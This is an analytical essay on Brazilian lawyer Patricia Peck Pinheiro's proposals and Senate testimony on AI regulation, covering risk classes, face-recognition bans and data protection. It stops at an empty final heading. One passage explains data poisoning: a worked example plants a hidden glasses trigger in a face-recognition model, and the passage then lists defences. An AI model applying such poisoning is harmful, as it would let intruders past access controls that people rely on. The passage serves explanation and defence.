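# Patricia Peck Pinheiro on Brazilian AI regulation, data protection and digital law

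## Her career, her public roles and the bills at issue

Patricia Peck Pinheiro is a Brazilian lawyer who specialises in digital law, the rules that govern data, software and conduct online. She earned her law degree and doctorate at the University of São Paulo, founded the firm Peck Advogados in 2004 and wrote the book *Direito Digital* ("Digital Law"). In 2022 she sent written proposals to the jurists drafting a general law on artificial intelligence for Brazil. She testified on the resulting bill in the Senate in October 2023 and July 2024. The bill has not yet become law.

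The central claim of *Direito Digital* is that digital law runs through every branch of law and is not a separate branch alongside criminal, labour or tax law. On this view, a contract made by e-mail is still a contract, and fraud committed through an app is still fraud. The lawyer's job is to work out how the existing rules apply and where they leave gaps. Anyone who holds this view will assume that a good deal of law already covers AI, and will ask what a special AI statute would add.

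Peck also runs a firm, Peck Advogados, that advises companies on these laws, so she has a stake in the outcome. A demanding AI law would bring the firm work but cost its clients money. Neither interest shows whether her arguments are right, but when she addresses Congress, she has clients who will have to comply with the law.

### The data protection law and her seat on its council

Brazil's general data protection law, Law 13.709 of 14 August 2018, is known by its Portuguese initials, LGPD. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation strongly influenced it. An organisation may process personal data (information about an identifiable person) only on one of the grounds listed in the law, such as consent. People can ask who holds their data and for what purpose, demand corrections and withdraw their consent. The law applies regardless of the technology used, so it covers an AI system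 that learns from personal data or helps to decide something about a particular person, just as it covers a paper file. In February 2022 Congress made data protection a fundamental right in the constitution and reserved the power to legislate on it to the federal level.

The ANPD, the national data protection authority, enforces the LGPD by issuing rules, carrying out inspections and imposing penalties. In 2018 the president vetoed the articles that created it, on the formal ground that only the executive may propose new executive bodies. A provisional measure restored them four months later and made the authority part of the Presidency. It did not become an autarchy, a public body with its own legal standing, until 2022. It appears in a March 2026 decree as the National Data Protection Agency, which has the same initials.

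Peck belonged to the CNPD, the National Council for the Protection of Personal Data and Privacy, which advises the ANPD and has no enforcement power. It may propose guidelines for a national data protection policy, report on how the government carries it out, suggest action to the ANPD, and organise studies and public hearings. Of its 23 full members, ten come from public bodies and the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee. The other thirteen represent society, with three seats each for civil-society organisations, research institutions and employers' confederations, and two each for data-processing businesses and the "labour sector".

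The ANPD invited nominations for those thirteen seats in February 2021 and received 122. Its directors shortlisted three people for each seat, and the president of the republic chose among them. Rael (2021) proposed the shortlists in *Voto nº 3/2021/ANPD/JR/DIR/ANPD/PROTOCOLO/PR* and placed Peck on the one for the first labour seat, with the backing of six organisations. Five represent companies or private institutions: machinery makers (Abimaq), pharmacy chains (Abrafarma), retailers (IDV), the drinks industry (Abrabe) and the owners of private universities (ABMES). The sixth was the Digital Law Academy. Both her rivals came from organised labour, one from the union federation Força Sindical and the other, Cláudio Rocha, from the union of staff at the federal regulatory agencies. The president appointed Peck as the full member and Rocha as her alternate.

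It is odd that trade associations sponsored the holder of a labour seat, since business already had five seats of its own on the council. This is partly because supporters had entered her in three categories at once. The ANPD's list of candidacies shows the six organisations as her sponsors under business, and an association of international relations professionals and the São Paulo section of the bar as her sponsors under labour. The law requires bodies that represent the labour sector, which need not be unions. Members sit in their own name, not as delegates, but even allowing for these rules, her seat is poor evidence that she spoke for workers.

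A decree of 9 August 2021 appointed the council's first members. Their terms were due to end on 8 August 2023 (Leitão, 2023, *Voto nº 18/2023/DIR/NR/ANPD*), about two months before Peck first testified on the AI bill. The rules allowed one reappointment, but it is unclear whether she served a second term.

Bioni (2023), in *Nota Pública do conselheiro Bruno Brioni sobre o CNPD 2021-2023*, a fellow member's account of his own term, put the effective working time at about nine months of the two years. The members spent the first months arguing over their rules of procedure, which they adopted only in March 2022. They stopped meeting after December 2022 because the new federal government had not yet named the council's president, who alone could call a meeting.

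The council did most of its work in between through five working groups, which it set up in April 2022. Peck coordinated the one on education, according to Bioni, a member of the group. The CNPD's *Relatório de Atividades 2022* (2022) lists her among the full members and attributes 13 deliverables to this group. One was a proposal for a national data protection day, which a bill of the same year, PL 2076/2022, took up. The group also held a public event in September 2022 with Brazilian and foreign speakers, compiled teaching material from data protection authorities abroad, and surveyed the guidance that public and private institutions give their staff. Bioni contributed a technical note arguing that a public fund for collective rights should help pay for education and research on data protection.

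Its most contested task concerned children. The ANPD was preparing a short statement on which of the LGPD's grounds permit an organisation to process the data of children and adolescents, and asked the council for advice. The education group handled the reply. Bioni, Danilo Doneda (a data protection scholar) and some others thought it too early for the council to take a position on such a complex matter. Bioni pressed for outside experts, and the council heard two: Isabella Henriques, director of the children's organisation Alana, and Marcel Leonardi. The majority then held that every ground in the law is available for children's data. Bioni dissented because he saw the question as one of protecting vulnerable people. Neither he nor the annual report records how Peck argued or voted, and her group's handling of the reply does not show that she shared the majority's view.

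The council seat has some value as a credential, because it gave Peck a close view of a young regulator at work and the group she led produced material. But the work was mostly educational, and none of the items that the CNPD singled out concerns AI. Bioni conceded that by mid-2023 the council had made little headway on its main statutory duties, which were to prepare guidelines for a national policy and yearly reports on how the government was carrying it out. Peck also had a personal link to the AI bill, since Bioni, then a fellow councillor, sat on the Commission of Jurists, the expert group that received her proposals in 2022.

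### Cybersecurity and the institutes

Her next public post was on CNCiber, the National Cybersecurity Committee, created by a decree of 26 December 2023. The Institutional Security Office's *Ordinance No. 6, of February 9, 2024* (2024) appointed its first members. Peck took the first of the seats for civil-society organisations that work on cybersecurity or on fundamental rights online. This timing matters for reading her testimony, because the committee did not exist in October 2023 and she was a member by July 2024. At the end of that year CNCiber (2024) approved new shortlists for its non-government seats, including hers, so someone else may now hold her seat.

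At the time of her testimony she was also president of the iStart institute, which had nominated her for one of the CNPD's research seats in 2021. In July 2024 she also represented two other institutes. Her public standing on AI therefore rests on several roles, including speaking for civil society on a government committee and advising companies for a living. Brazilian rules on such committee seats allow this combination, as the range of her 2021 nominations shows.

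### The bills and where they stand

Brazil's Congress has considered two main AI bills, both known by their numbers. PL stands for *projeto de lei* (bill), and the number after the slash is the year the bill was introduced. PL 21/2020 consists mainly of general principles for developing and using AI. PL 2338/2023 is denser. It gives rights to people affected by AI systems and imposes duties on those who develop and use the systems, with the duties varying by risk classification.

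Risk classification means sorting AI systems by the harm they could do. The law bans some uses outright because the possible harm is too grave. High-risk uses remain lawful if the people responsible meet extra duties, such as assessing a system's effects and keeping records of how it works. All other uses carry light duties. The classification depends mainly on how a system is used. The same image-recognition model can sort a family's holiday photographs or pick a suspect out of a crowd, and the second use should concern a legislator much more. Such a bill also differs from the LGPD, which applies when someone processes personal data. A system that controls a power grid could rank as high-risk even if it processes no personal data.

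Much of the dispute over a law that sorts AI uses into classes is therefore about which uses belong in each class, who may move them, and whether an exception for one user is broad enough to defeat the rule. A bill of principles avoids those disputes but gives developers little practical guidance.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2020 | PL 21/2020 starts in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, which later passes it and sends it to the Senate |
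| 2022 | The Commission of Jurists takes submissions, Peck's among them, and drafts a new text |
| 2023 | The new text enters the Senate as PL 2338/2023; a temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, begins hearings and Peck testifies in October |
| July 2024 | Peck testifies again |
| 10 December 2024 | The Senate passes PL 2338/2023, which goes to the Chamber |
| 27 November 2026 | The bill is still in the Chamber, with no sign of a vote on it |

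The bill has been delayed in the Chamber for almost two years. Its rapporteur there, the deputy who writes the report and proposes changes for the house to vote on, is Aguinaldo Ribeiro of Progressistas. In early June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Ribeiro was still drafting, and Motta wanted an understanding with the Senate first, as O Dia's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026) reported. That condition makes sense procedurally because PL 2338/2023 began in the Senate, so senators would decide whether to accept any changes the Chamber makes.

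By mid-July the leadership had postponed the vote until after the year's elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described the result for companies as a regulatory vacuum, but also reported that the Superior Electoral Court had imposed strict requirements for the 2026 campaign, to which companies had to adapt at once. Courts and regulators can bind AI users while Congress waits, which is roughly what one would expect from the thesis of *Direito Digital*.

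Ribeiro remained in charge of the bill through the campaign. In August he argued that Brazil should not miss its chance to lead in the new digital economy, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). His critics fear that he will weaken the bill. Prado (2026), in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*, reported at the end of November that he had defended looser rules on AI use, had visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a publicly funded trip, and had been rapporteur for tax breaks for data centres that the government first costed at 7.2 billion reais over three years. In the same article, Humberto Ribeiro, a director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil, accused him of hollowing out AI regulation. The "Big Tech bill" in the headline is a separate proposal to give Brazil's competition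 authority more power over digital platforms.

The accusation comes from opponents and concerns the deputy's general direction more than any particular clause. Still, it suggests that the Chamber might lighten the text's duties on developers and users. For now, the version of 10 December 2024 is the latest that either house has approved, so it is the right one to compare with Peck's proposals.

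## What she thinks an AI law should contain

Peck made her first detailed proposals in response to PL 21/2020, which the Chamber passed on 29 September 2021. The bill is short, with ten articles (Federal Senate report, 2024). Its principles include the centrality of human beings, non-discrimination, transparency and explainability, security and accountability, according to Palhares's *Câmara dos Deputados aprova Projeto de Lei que cria Marco Legal* (2021). The bill also protects freedom of business models and encourages companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, according to Mayer Brown's *Projeto de Lei sobre o desenvolvimento e aplicação de Inteligência Artificial* (2021).

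The bill did not specify consequences for breaking its principles. FGV (2022), a technical note from the Getulio Vargas Foundation, called the bill's approach an ethical framework and noted the lack of penalties. The neutrality clause, for example, only recommends that developers and operators try to identify and reduce biases that conflict with existing law, so a company that never looked for bias would not breach it. The digital-rights coalition CDR warned that the text might amount to an insufficient set of principles without effective mechanisms, according to Senado Federal (2022), a draft overview of the submissions.

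### The 2022 submission

Peck sent *Contribuições para Regulação de Inteligência Artificial* (Pinheiro, 2022) to the Commission of Jurists on 13 May and replaced it with a new version (Pinheiro, 2022) on 10 June. Four colleagues from her firm also signed, but the text names her as its organiser and co-author.

Her main criticism of PL 21/2020, similar to CDR's, was that no rule in it obliges an "agent" to follow the principles and that it is unclear who the agent is. She still wanted a substantial chapter of principles. In May she found those in PL 21/2020 consistent with fundamental rights and with UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and advised the jurists to carry them over with some rewording. The June text omits that endorsement, recommends replacing the overly generic wording, and adds eleven principles from the legal scholar Fabiano Hartmann Peixoto, including authentic datasets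 and special care for vulnerable people.

Pinheiro's June text proposes a hybrid of detailed legislation and rules left to regulators. On what it calls the horizontal axis, every AI system must meet ethical principles and minimum requirements set by law. On the vertical axis, existing regulators write further rules for their own sectors, but only for systems in the top three of five risk bands (relevant, high and unacceptable). Systems in the two lowest bands, "mitigated" and "low", need no such rules. Both versions argue against relying on either approach alone, because fixed concepts and rigid rules would soon be obsolete or would block new technology, and leaving everything to regulators under an open-ended statute would give no legal certainty, since each body would decide in its own way and in its own time.

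She saw no need for a new AI authority at that stage. Each regulator would set up an AI ethics committee, and the committees would meet in a National Commission with members from both houses of Congress. An observatory under the Commission would bring in civil society and business, and could run tests and technical audits. The statute would have to name each regulator and limit its powers, because under Brazilian law a regulation cannot create obligations that have no basis in a statute.

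This design answers the complaint about PL 21/2020 better than a longer list of principles would, because someone would at least have the job of enforcing the law. The design also has weaknesses. The June text gives software that chooses job candidates as an example of high risk, but employers in any sector can use it, so it is not obvious which regulator would write the rules. The National Commission would "coordinate and guide" the regulators but would have no clear power to settle disagreements between them. The text also calls the rules that state regulators would issue "self-regulation", which makes the plan sound less strict than it is.

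In the rest of the submission, Peck wrote that people should know whether they are dealing with an AI or a human, and should be able to understand how an AI reached a result. She accepted limits on this duty to explain, because requiring explanations can make some systems less accurate and companies have trade secrets to protect. She suggested that the law could provide for an audit when a company claims secrecy. She wanted human intervention in specific cases, such as a conflict with fundamental rights, but not for every automated decision. Systems in the relevant and high bands would need repeated risk assessments covering foreseeable misuse, the measures taken and the remaining risk. Regulators could add steps to these assessments but not remove them.

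Two changes between the May and June versions matter for what she later told the Senate. Under the May text, sector regulators would write rules only for the "relevant" risk band, while the June text extends this to the high and unacceptable bands. The May text gave police use of face recognition as an example of high risk. The June text replaces that sentence with a remark that such systems and discrimination are being discussed, but it still lists biometric identification among high-risk examples taken from the European proposal.

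She also asked the jurists to keep the digital education provisions from another bill, PL 872/2021. The submission cites her own institute, iStart, as an example of the non-profit bodies that, if strengthened, could mediate between the market and society. Supporting digital education is reasonable, but her institute might benefit from the policy she recommended.

### The testimony of October 2023

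Peck testified by video on 26 October 2023 as president of iStart, with up to ten minutes to speak. The official transcript is the Senado Federal's *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023).

She told the senators that Brazil needed a law because people were already using AI and feeling its effects. But laws on technology become outdated, she argued, because technology and social habits change faster than Congress can legislate. AI is also hard to define because it has many types, degrees of autonomy and uses across the economy. She therefore concluded that the law should contain only what is essential and need not repeat what other laws already cover, such as the LGPD's ban on discriminatory processing.

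Nearly everyone at the hearing accepted that AI changes quickly, but they drew different conclusions. Senator Izalci Lucas feared that Brazil was regulating something it did not yet understand. Rodrigo Badaró, of the council that oversees public prosecutors, praised Peck's remarks and then asked whether it might be better to interpret the principles already in the constitution and wait for harm to occur. Fernanda Rodrigues of IRIS, a research institute on internet and society, thought rapid change was no reason to hold back from regulating. The risk that a law will become obsolete is a good reason to keep technical detail out of it, but a much weaker reason to leave out lasting rights or duties, which need not mention any particular technology.

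Peck's next step was to judge risk sector by sector, and she mentioned smart cars, health care algorithms, smart cities and video surveillance with face recognition. She argued that this allows a more accurate assessment than generic wording, which may prove unusable or hold back innovation. Her argument has some merit, because a wrong diagnosis and a badly timed traffic light cause very different harms. Two other speakers preferred a finer division. Leonardo Parentoni, a law professor, wanted to regulate the particular application within a sector, and Ana Carla Bliacheriene of the University of São Paulo said that risk lies in the activity, not the area. Their approach seems better, since a hospital may use AI both to read scans and to order bed linen, which carry different risks.

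In support, Peck said that more than 21 countries had already regulated some aspect of AI and had started with part of it. She named neither the countries nor a source. Her own June submission only partly supports the general pattern. In it, she described China as writing rules for key sectors and the United States as leaving room for states and industries, but the European Union as proposing a single regulation for all sectors. Even if the figure is right, it shows only that starting with partial rules is common, not that it works better.

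### Built-in requirements

The most distinctive part of her testimony was a short list of duties that a developer would have to meet before releasing any AI system. She called them obligations "de fábrica" (from the factory). The June submission explains the idea behind them by citing the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued that software code works as a kind of law because it controls what people can do. Code can therefore prevent violations that courts and police would otherwise deal with afterward.

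Peck wanted developers to build signs into AI systems so that people would know they were dealing with a machine. The signs could be visible or audible, so that people with disabilities would notice them too. She was concerned about fraud, including scams that use deepfakes (synthetic images, video or voices that imitate real people). In 2022 she had treated such disclosure as part of general transparency, with specific obligations for higher-risk systems such as those that detect emotions or manipulate content. She later proposed it for all AI systems.

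This is the easiest of her requirements to build. A chatbot can show a permanent label, and a telephone agent can identify itself as a machine at the start of a call. A tester can check that the notice appears on every screen, that screen readers can read it, and that the system does not deny being a machine when asked. The requirement makes most sense for systems that deal with people, and less for one such as a robot that looks for pests in a field. It would do less against fraud than Peck's reasoning suggests, because a criminal who clones a voice will leave out or remove the announcement. It would still help people recognise legitimate systems and give prosecutors another offence to charge.

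It is also unclear who the "factory" is. Carlos Affonso de Souza, speaking at the same hearing for the internet association Abranet, pointed out that one company may develop a general model that many others train further and build into their own products. The first company cannot know what every screen will look like. A workable rule would probably have to place the duty on whoever releases the finished product to the public, and require the model's developer to make compliance possible.

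Peck argued that an algorithm, like a person, should not be able to escape responsibility by pleading ignorance of the law in force. For example, she said a smart car should not leave the factory without knowing the national traffic code.

A duty for the car to know the traffic code makes sense only if "knowing" means behaving as the code requires, because the car could store every article in its memory and still drive through a red light. A developer would begin by turning the rules into instructions that software can apply, such as obeying speed limits, stopping at red lights and giving way to pedestrians. Engineers could then run the car through thousands of simulated situations, repeat the important ones on a closed track and record each violation. The duty would have to continue after the car left the factory, since the car would need updates when the code changed or a city lowered a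 speed limit.

Other parts of traffic law are harder to translate into code. A duty to drive with due care depends on judgement, and rules can conflict, for example when a car must cross a solid line to avoid a child. Pinheiro observes in her June text that laws are flexible and ambiguous, while rules in code leave little room for ambiguity. Less ambiguity is an advantage for a speed limit, but for due care it means an engineer has to decide in advance what a judge would normally decide afterwards.

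Someone would also have to choose a pass mark, and Peck did not suggest one. It could be demanding. Senator Marcos Pontes, a former test pilot, told the hearing that to certify an automatic landing system for passenger flights, its makers must show an accident rate of something like one in a billion landings. By a standard statistical rule, if a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that rate by trial alone would therefore take about three billion landings without an accident. Any similar standard for cars would have to rely on simulation and design analysis as well as road tests.

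The car is also an easy example, because it has one main task and one main legal code to follow. A general chatbot may have to deal with tax, medicine, family law and the rules of several thousand municipalities, and no developer could test it against all the law in force. The requirement works best where a sector regulator can say which rules apply. That fits Peck's sectoral approach but not her wish to apply the requirement to any AI.

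Peck briefly mentioned a duty to report to and cooperate with authorities, but did not say what an AI should report, to whom, or whether the machine or the company should do it. A modest version would require the system to keep a record of its operation, and the company to report serious accidents and hand over records when a court orders it. Developers can build and test this, for instance by staging a crash and checking that the record survives.

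Requiring the AI to denounce its users would be very different. A car would report its owner for speeding, and a chatbot would search private conversations for signs of crime. The chatbot would have to monitor everyone, including people who confide in it about their health or a legal problem, which would conflict with the constitutional right to data protection. It would also produce many false reports. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 reveals a crime, and the system catches 99% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would correctly report 99 and wrongly report about 10,000, so roughly 99 in every 100 reports would concern innocent people. Nothing in her testimony shows that Peck had this version in mind, but a statute that copied her phrase without further limits could allow it.

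### Between principles and specific rules

Just before Peck, Marcela Mattiuzzo spoke for Ibrac, an institute that studies competition, consumer affairs and trade. She described two positions on AI law. Some people think Brazil still lacks a well-developed AI strategy, so it should pass a law that sets out principles and goals but no specific rules. Others want specific rules now to guide how the technology develops, including rights for the people affected and obligations for developers and operators. Mattiuzzo said PL 21/2020 reflected the first position and PL 2338/2023 the second. Ibrac did not choose between them, but asked that any rules fit a national strategy and complained that PL 2338/2023 gave people the same rights whatever a system's level of risk.

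Peck drew on both positions. She wanted a short statute with standard concepts and principles that follow UNESCO and the OECD, which is close to the first position. Her built-in requirements belong to the second, since they are specific obligations on developers. They resemble the seat belt requirement, an example Mattiuzzo gave later in the hearing. It restricts manufacturers and costs them money, but people now accept it as sensible. An inspector can see whether a car has a seat belt, though, and only the first of Peck's requirements is nearly as easy to check.

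Peck said much less about the rights of the people affected. Estela Aranha of the Justice Ministry, who spoke next, argued that everyone agrees on the principles and that the hard part is making them binding. Aranha defended general rights to an explanation and to contest a decision, partly because Europeans already have rights under their data protection law that Brazilians lack. Peck's 2022 submission had supported explanation, review and human intervention, so her brief testimony doesn't necessarily mean she had changed her mind. But if a law contained only what she listed in October 2023, someone wrongly refused a job by an algorithm would have little to rely on beyond existing law.

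Several of her proposals appeared in PL 2338/2023 as speakers described it that day. Aranha mentioned a right to know in advance about interactions with AI systems. Cynthia Picolo of Lapin, a public-policy laboratory, pointed to impact assessments and to a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing new systems, which Peck had recommended in 2022. No speaker described a duty on AI systems to know the law or report offences. The speakers were describing the bill as it stood in October 2023, and the text approved in December 2024 may differ.

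The similarities do not show that Peck influenced the jurists either. Her submission took the sandbox from Brazil's national AI strategy and modelled one of its bans on the European proposal. The jurists also knew the European work, and Mattiuzzo said its influence was explicit in their report.

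## Risk classes and face recognition in private security

Peck testified again on 1 July 2024, by video, as the first of seven speakers at a committee hearing on how the AI bill should classify risk. In October 2023 she had argued for a short law in general terms. This time, according to the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), she went through particular articles of the draft.

### How the draft sorted AI systems

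Senator Eduardo Gomes, the committee's rapporteur, wrote the draft, reworking PL 2338/2023 to include parts of nine other bills. Article 12 of the draft in *Parecer* (Gomes, 2024) required both a system's developer and the organisation deploying it to make a preliminary assessment of its risk level before releasing or using it, and to keep the record for five years even if the risk was low. The authority in charge could later reclassify the system after giving notice and hearing the company's defence.

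Article 13 banned seven kinds of system as "excessive risk". They included systems that manipulate people subliminally, government systems that score citizens on their social behaviour, autonomous weapons and, with exceptions, live face recognition in public places. Article 14 listed thirteen high-risk uses, such as hiring, medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles and the monitoring of students. For these, the people responsible had to test the system, log its operation and assess its effects on fundamental rights. Articles 15 and 16 let regulators add to the high-risk list and let sector regulators specify which uses belonged on it.

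### Her four objections

Peck first said that it would be hard to classify a system correctly. This is a fair point about products sold before their use is settled. A company may sell the same face-matching software to one customer for unlocking an office door and to another for scanning a crowd. Article 12 did not specify whose assessment would prevail if developer and customer disagreed. Ana Bialer, who spoke for the business group Movimento Brasil Competitivo, added that companies could ask the authorities to take a system off the high-risk list, but that the draft had no criteria for deciding such requests. Mateus Costa-Ribeiro, founder of the startup Talisman IA, complained that even software for telling cats from dogs would need an assessment. Article 12 allowed sector regulators to simplify or waive the assessment, which would address his example once they had written the rules.

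Her second objection concerned reclassification. Companies invest in AI for the medium to long term, she said, and a later change of class could bring new costs or even make the system unlawful. The draft gave some ground for this worry. Article 22 gave public bodies a reasonable period to adapt their existing high-risk systems, but article 12 gave no such period to a private company whose system moved up a class. The risk of a ban was smaller than she implied, because articles 15 and 16 let regulators extend only the high-risk list, though an authority could still decide that an existing system fell under one of the bans in article 13.

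Some power to reclassify is also hard to avoid, since without it a company's assessment of its own product would be final. Gomes defended regulators' power to update the lists by arguing that technology moves faster than Congress, the same argument Peck makes for a short law. A transition period would have addressed most of Peck's concern without removing the power.

Third, she objected to listing banned systems in the statute, because the same technology can have different effects in different uses. The lawyers' institute IAB took a similar view of the next draft, warning that rules based on technological standards soon become obsolete. But most of article 13 described purposes and effects, so a ban on government social scoring, for example, would not become outdated if someone invented a better way to calculate the scores. Her objection applies better to remote biometric identification,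 where the draft did name a technique.

She also found some of the wording too open, such as the phrase about systems that cause or are "likely to cause" harm to safety or other fundamental rights. The phrase appeared in the bans on subliminal techniques and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, so likely harm alone did not make a system illegal. But those bans set no minimum for how likely or serious the harm had to be, and they covered unintended effects. Bialer found a similar problem in the ban on systems that make it possible to produce child sexual abuse material, because the ban could cover general tools that someone might misuse as well as tools built for that purpose.

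These last two complaints are difficult to satisfy together. A list of named systems makes it clear to companies how their systems are classified but may become outdated, while a general test of risk lasts longer but leaves more to interpretation. The general criteria Peck prefers would therefore make the vagueness worse unless regulators filled in the detail, and they would need the power to revise it.

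### Face recognition outside the police

Her main example was item VII of article 13, which banned real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. Identification works out who someone is, for instance by comparing every face that passes a camera with a list of wanted people. The draft distinguished it from authentication, which checks whether a person is who they claim to be, usually by comparing their face with one stored record.

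The ban had four exceptions:

- criminal investigations, with a judge's prior authorisation, reasonable signs that the suspect was involved, no other way to obtain the evidence, and an offence that was not minor;
- searches for crime victims or missing people, and grave and imminent threats to life or physical safety;
- people caught in the act of a crime with a maximum sentence above two years, with immediate notice to a judge;
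- the recapture of escaped defendants and the enforcement of arrest warrants and court-ordered restrictions.

Peck said that these exceptions were written for public security and left doubt about private security in shopping centres, shops, bank branches, schools, sports arenas and clubs. She thought the problem might also affect farms and factories that use drones to watch their perimeters.

She was right that the draft had no exception for private security. But the natural reading is that it banned several of her examples, so it left less doubt about them than she suggested. The ban on social scoring applied expressly to public authorities, whereas item VII had no such limit and so covered private users too. The exception for threats to life did not specify who could rely on it, which gave private users some room to argue. But every use under item VII had to serve the public interest under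 judicial control, and a public official had to review the system's result, so a shop's security team could not meet the conditions alone.

Article 14 did not help them either. Its item on biometrics covered only emotion recognition, and it excluded systems that merely confirm a particular person's identity. Gomes had cut back the biometric entries in the high-risk list, arguing that mass use had shown such systems generally lack the potential to cause significant harm. That argument is hard to reconcile with banning the live version as an excessive risk. His cuts also meant that live identification in public was banned while most other biometric identification was not even listed as high-risk.

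A shopping centre is the clearest case, since it is private property but accessible to the public in the ordinary sense that anyone can walk in. If its cameras compared shoppers' faces with a list of suspected thieves, item VII would ban the system, because matching someone suspected of an earlier theft does not catch them in the act, and the centre has no court order. Item VII would not affect cameras that only count visitors, or a search through yesterday's recordings, which does not happen in real time.

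At a **school**, the rules depend on where the camera is and what it does. A turnstile that checks a pupil's face against that pupil's own record performs authentication, so the ban does not apply. Cameras that follow pupils around the building might count as student monitoring, a high-risk use. A camera that identifies passers-by outside the gate would probably fall under the ban. Inside, the ban's scope depends largely on whether a school with controlled entry is "accessible to the public", a term the draft's list of definitions omitted.

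Peck stressed that schools had invested heavily in security since the previous year, and mentioned attacks on them. The exception for imminent threats might cover an attack in progress, but it would not clearly allow a school to scan every face beforehand in case of an attack. Face recognition would also do little against an attacker who was not on any list. A system that detects weapons could help more, and item VII would not apply to it because such a system does not identify anyone by their body.

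A **stadium** combines both functions. Checking a ticket holder against the photograph registered with the ticket is authentication. Scanning the stands for people on the club's own blacklist is live identification, and the stands may still count as a public place even though entry requires a ticket. The draft allowed the enforcement of judicial restrictions, so the police could look for people whom a court had banned from matches. That exception is close to what Peck wanted, but it would not let the club choose whom to look for.

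The farm is her weakest example. A drone that reports a person or a truck crossing a fence does not identify anyone, and a fenced field is not normally open to the public. The ban would apply only if the drone also recognised faces and flew over a public place such as a road.

Peck found a real problem for businesses that already used live face recognition. She described the passage that caused it as unclear, but it may have been a deliberate choice to keep private companies from identifying people in public.

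### Her two remedies

Peck suggested that the senators either take named technologies and applications out of the law and keep only the criteria for judging risk, or add exceptions to article 13. She proposed exceptions for private security and prevention, for the performance of contracts, and for protecting vulnerable people, including children.

Taking live face recognition out would also have removed the ban on police use and the conditions on its exceptions. Regulators could then have classed the technology as high-risk under article 15, whose criteria included large scale, discriminatory bias and effects on vulnerable groups. That would have been close to her 2022 submission, but until regulators acted, companies and police forces would have had more freedom than under the draft.

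Her proposed exceptions were too broad as she described them. Almost any security camera serves "prevention", and a shop could try to write face recognition into a customer contract. The police exceptions at least specified crimes, emergencies or court orders. A narrower exception for private users could limit the list to people under a court order, require the immediate deletion of all other faces, and require a trained person to check each match before a guard approached anyone. Peck accepted that the law should guard against bias and discrimination, but did not propose such conditions.

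### Data poisoning and security from the factory

Peck also thought the draft had too little about the built-in requirements she had called for in 2023, especially on cybersecurity. She gave the example of data poisoning, which she called one of the most serious risks in AI systems.

Data poisoning means tampering with the data from which an AI system learns. During training, a developer shows a model many examples and adjusts it until its answers fit them, so if an attacker adds false examples, the model learns from those too. Some attacks make the model less accurate, while others plant a hidden rule. For example, an attacker could add photographs of many different people wearing the same unusual glasses, all labelled as one authorised employee. The system may then learn to let in anyone who wears those glasses. It could still pass every test on ordinary photographs, because the fault appears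 only when someone wears the glasses.

Developers can reduce the risk by recording where their data came from, restricting who can change it, looking for suspicious groups of examples and testing the model for hidden triggers. None of this guarantees a clean model, particularly if the developer collected huge amounts of material from the internet. A face-recognition system's list of enrolled faces also needs protection, because someone who adds a false entry can fool the system without touching its training.

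The draft did more to address data poisoning than Peck suggested. Article 17 required security measures throughout the life of any AI system, including measures against unauthorised access and "corruption of data", which plausibly covers poisoning. But it set no minimum standard, and sector regulators could relax the duty, so her call for minimum requirements had some merit. Naming data poisoning in the statute would, however, seem inconsistent with her complaint about excessive technical detail. A general duty backed by updated technical standards would fit her approach better.

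Senator Marcos Pontes, who chaired the hearing, told Peck that he strongly agreed with her, especially about details that would soon become obsolete. He also called security from the start of a project essential, and thought it belonged in the law because it would still matter in five or ten years. His view on reclassification differed from hers more than his stated agreement suggested. He wanted a committee to update the risk tables regularly, since a high-risk use today might be low-risk tomorrow, or the reverse.

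Pontes had proposed and defended his own, more principle-based version of the bill before she spoke, so she did not change his mind. He did not comment on whether shops or schools should be able to use live face recognition. At the end he called the panel's views almost unanimous, but the Senado Federal's *Resultado da 17ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) lists speakers mainly from industry bodies and technology companies. Nobody on the panel argued for tighter limits on face recognition.

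### The case for tighter limits

Those arguments came from outside the hearing. In May 2024 the Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR, 2024) and other groups proposed changing the face-recognition clause of an earlier draft and restoring part of the original high-risk list. In July the coalition published an open letter calling for a ban on police use, as Biometric Update reported in *As Brazil debates AI bill, calls for facial recognition bans emerge*. Peck and these critics disliked the exceptions in item VII for different reasons, since Peck wanted more exceptions for private users and the critics wanted fewer for the police.

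Part of their case is that the technology makes errors. In Rio de Janeiro, 10% of the stops that military police made using face recognition in a period beginning 31 December 2023 were false positives, according to figures presented at a state assembly hearing and reported by Brasil de Fato. The figure excludes false alerts that officers dismissed before approaching anyone.

Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025), a joint statement with CDR and other groups, described cases of misidentification. In April 2025 police held an 80-year-old man for ten hours after São Paulo's camera system, Smart Sampa, mistook him for a wanted rapist. In Sergipe in 2024, a system misidentified the same woman twice at one event. The groups argued that errors fall disproportionately on black people and women, though they gave no comparative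 rates. They also objected to the cost, putting Bahia's spending on face recognition since 2019 at 600 million reais.

These cases show that innocent people can be detained because of errors, but not how common such errors are. They also involve the police, so they do not settle the question of private security. A shop cannot jail anyone for ten hours, and a well-run private system might make fewer mistakes. Still, false alerts could easily outnumber real ones, as they would with a chatbot that reported crimes. A system that wrongly matched one in 1,000 of a shopping centre's 40,000 daily visitors would flag about 40 innocent people a day, and perhaps four real thieves. Also, no judge has checked whether the people on a private blacklist belong there.

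Rodrigues (2025), in *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial*, reported on a study by the Federal Public Defender's Office and the research centre CESeC, which found that people may not know a camera is identifying them and so may have no chance to object. The study found that public security bodies were the main users of face recognition. The lack of awareness is a reason for strict rules on private users too, since a shopper who does not know about the system cannot correct its mistake or choose another shop.

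### What became of the clause

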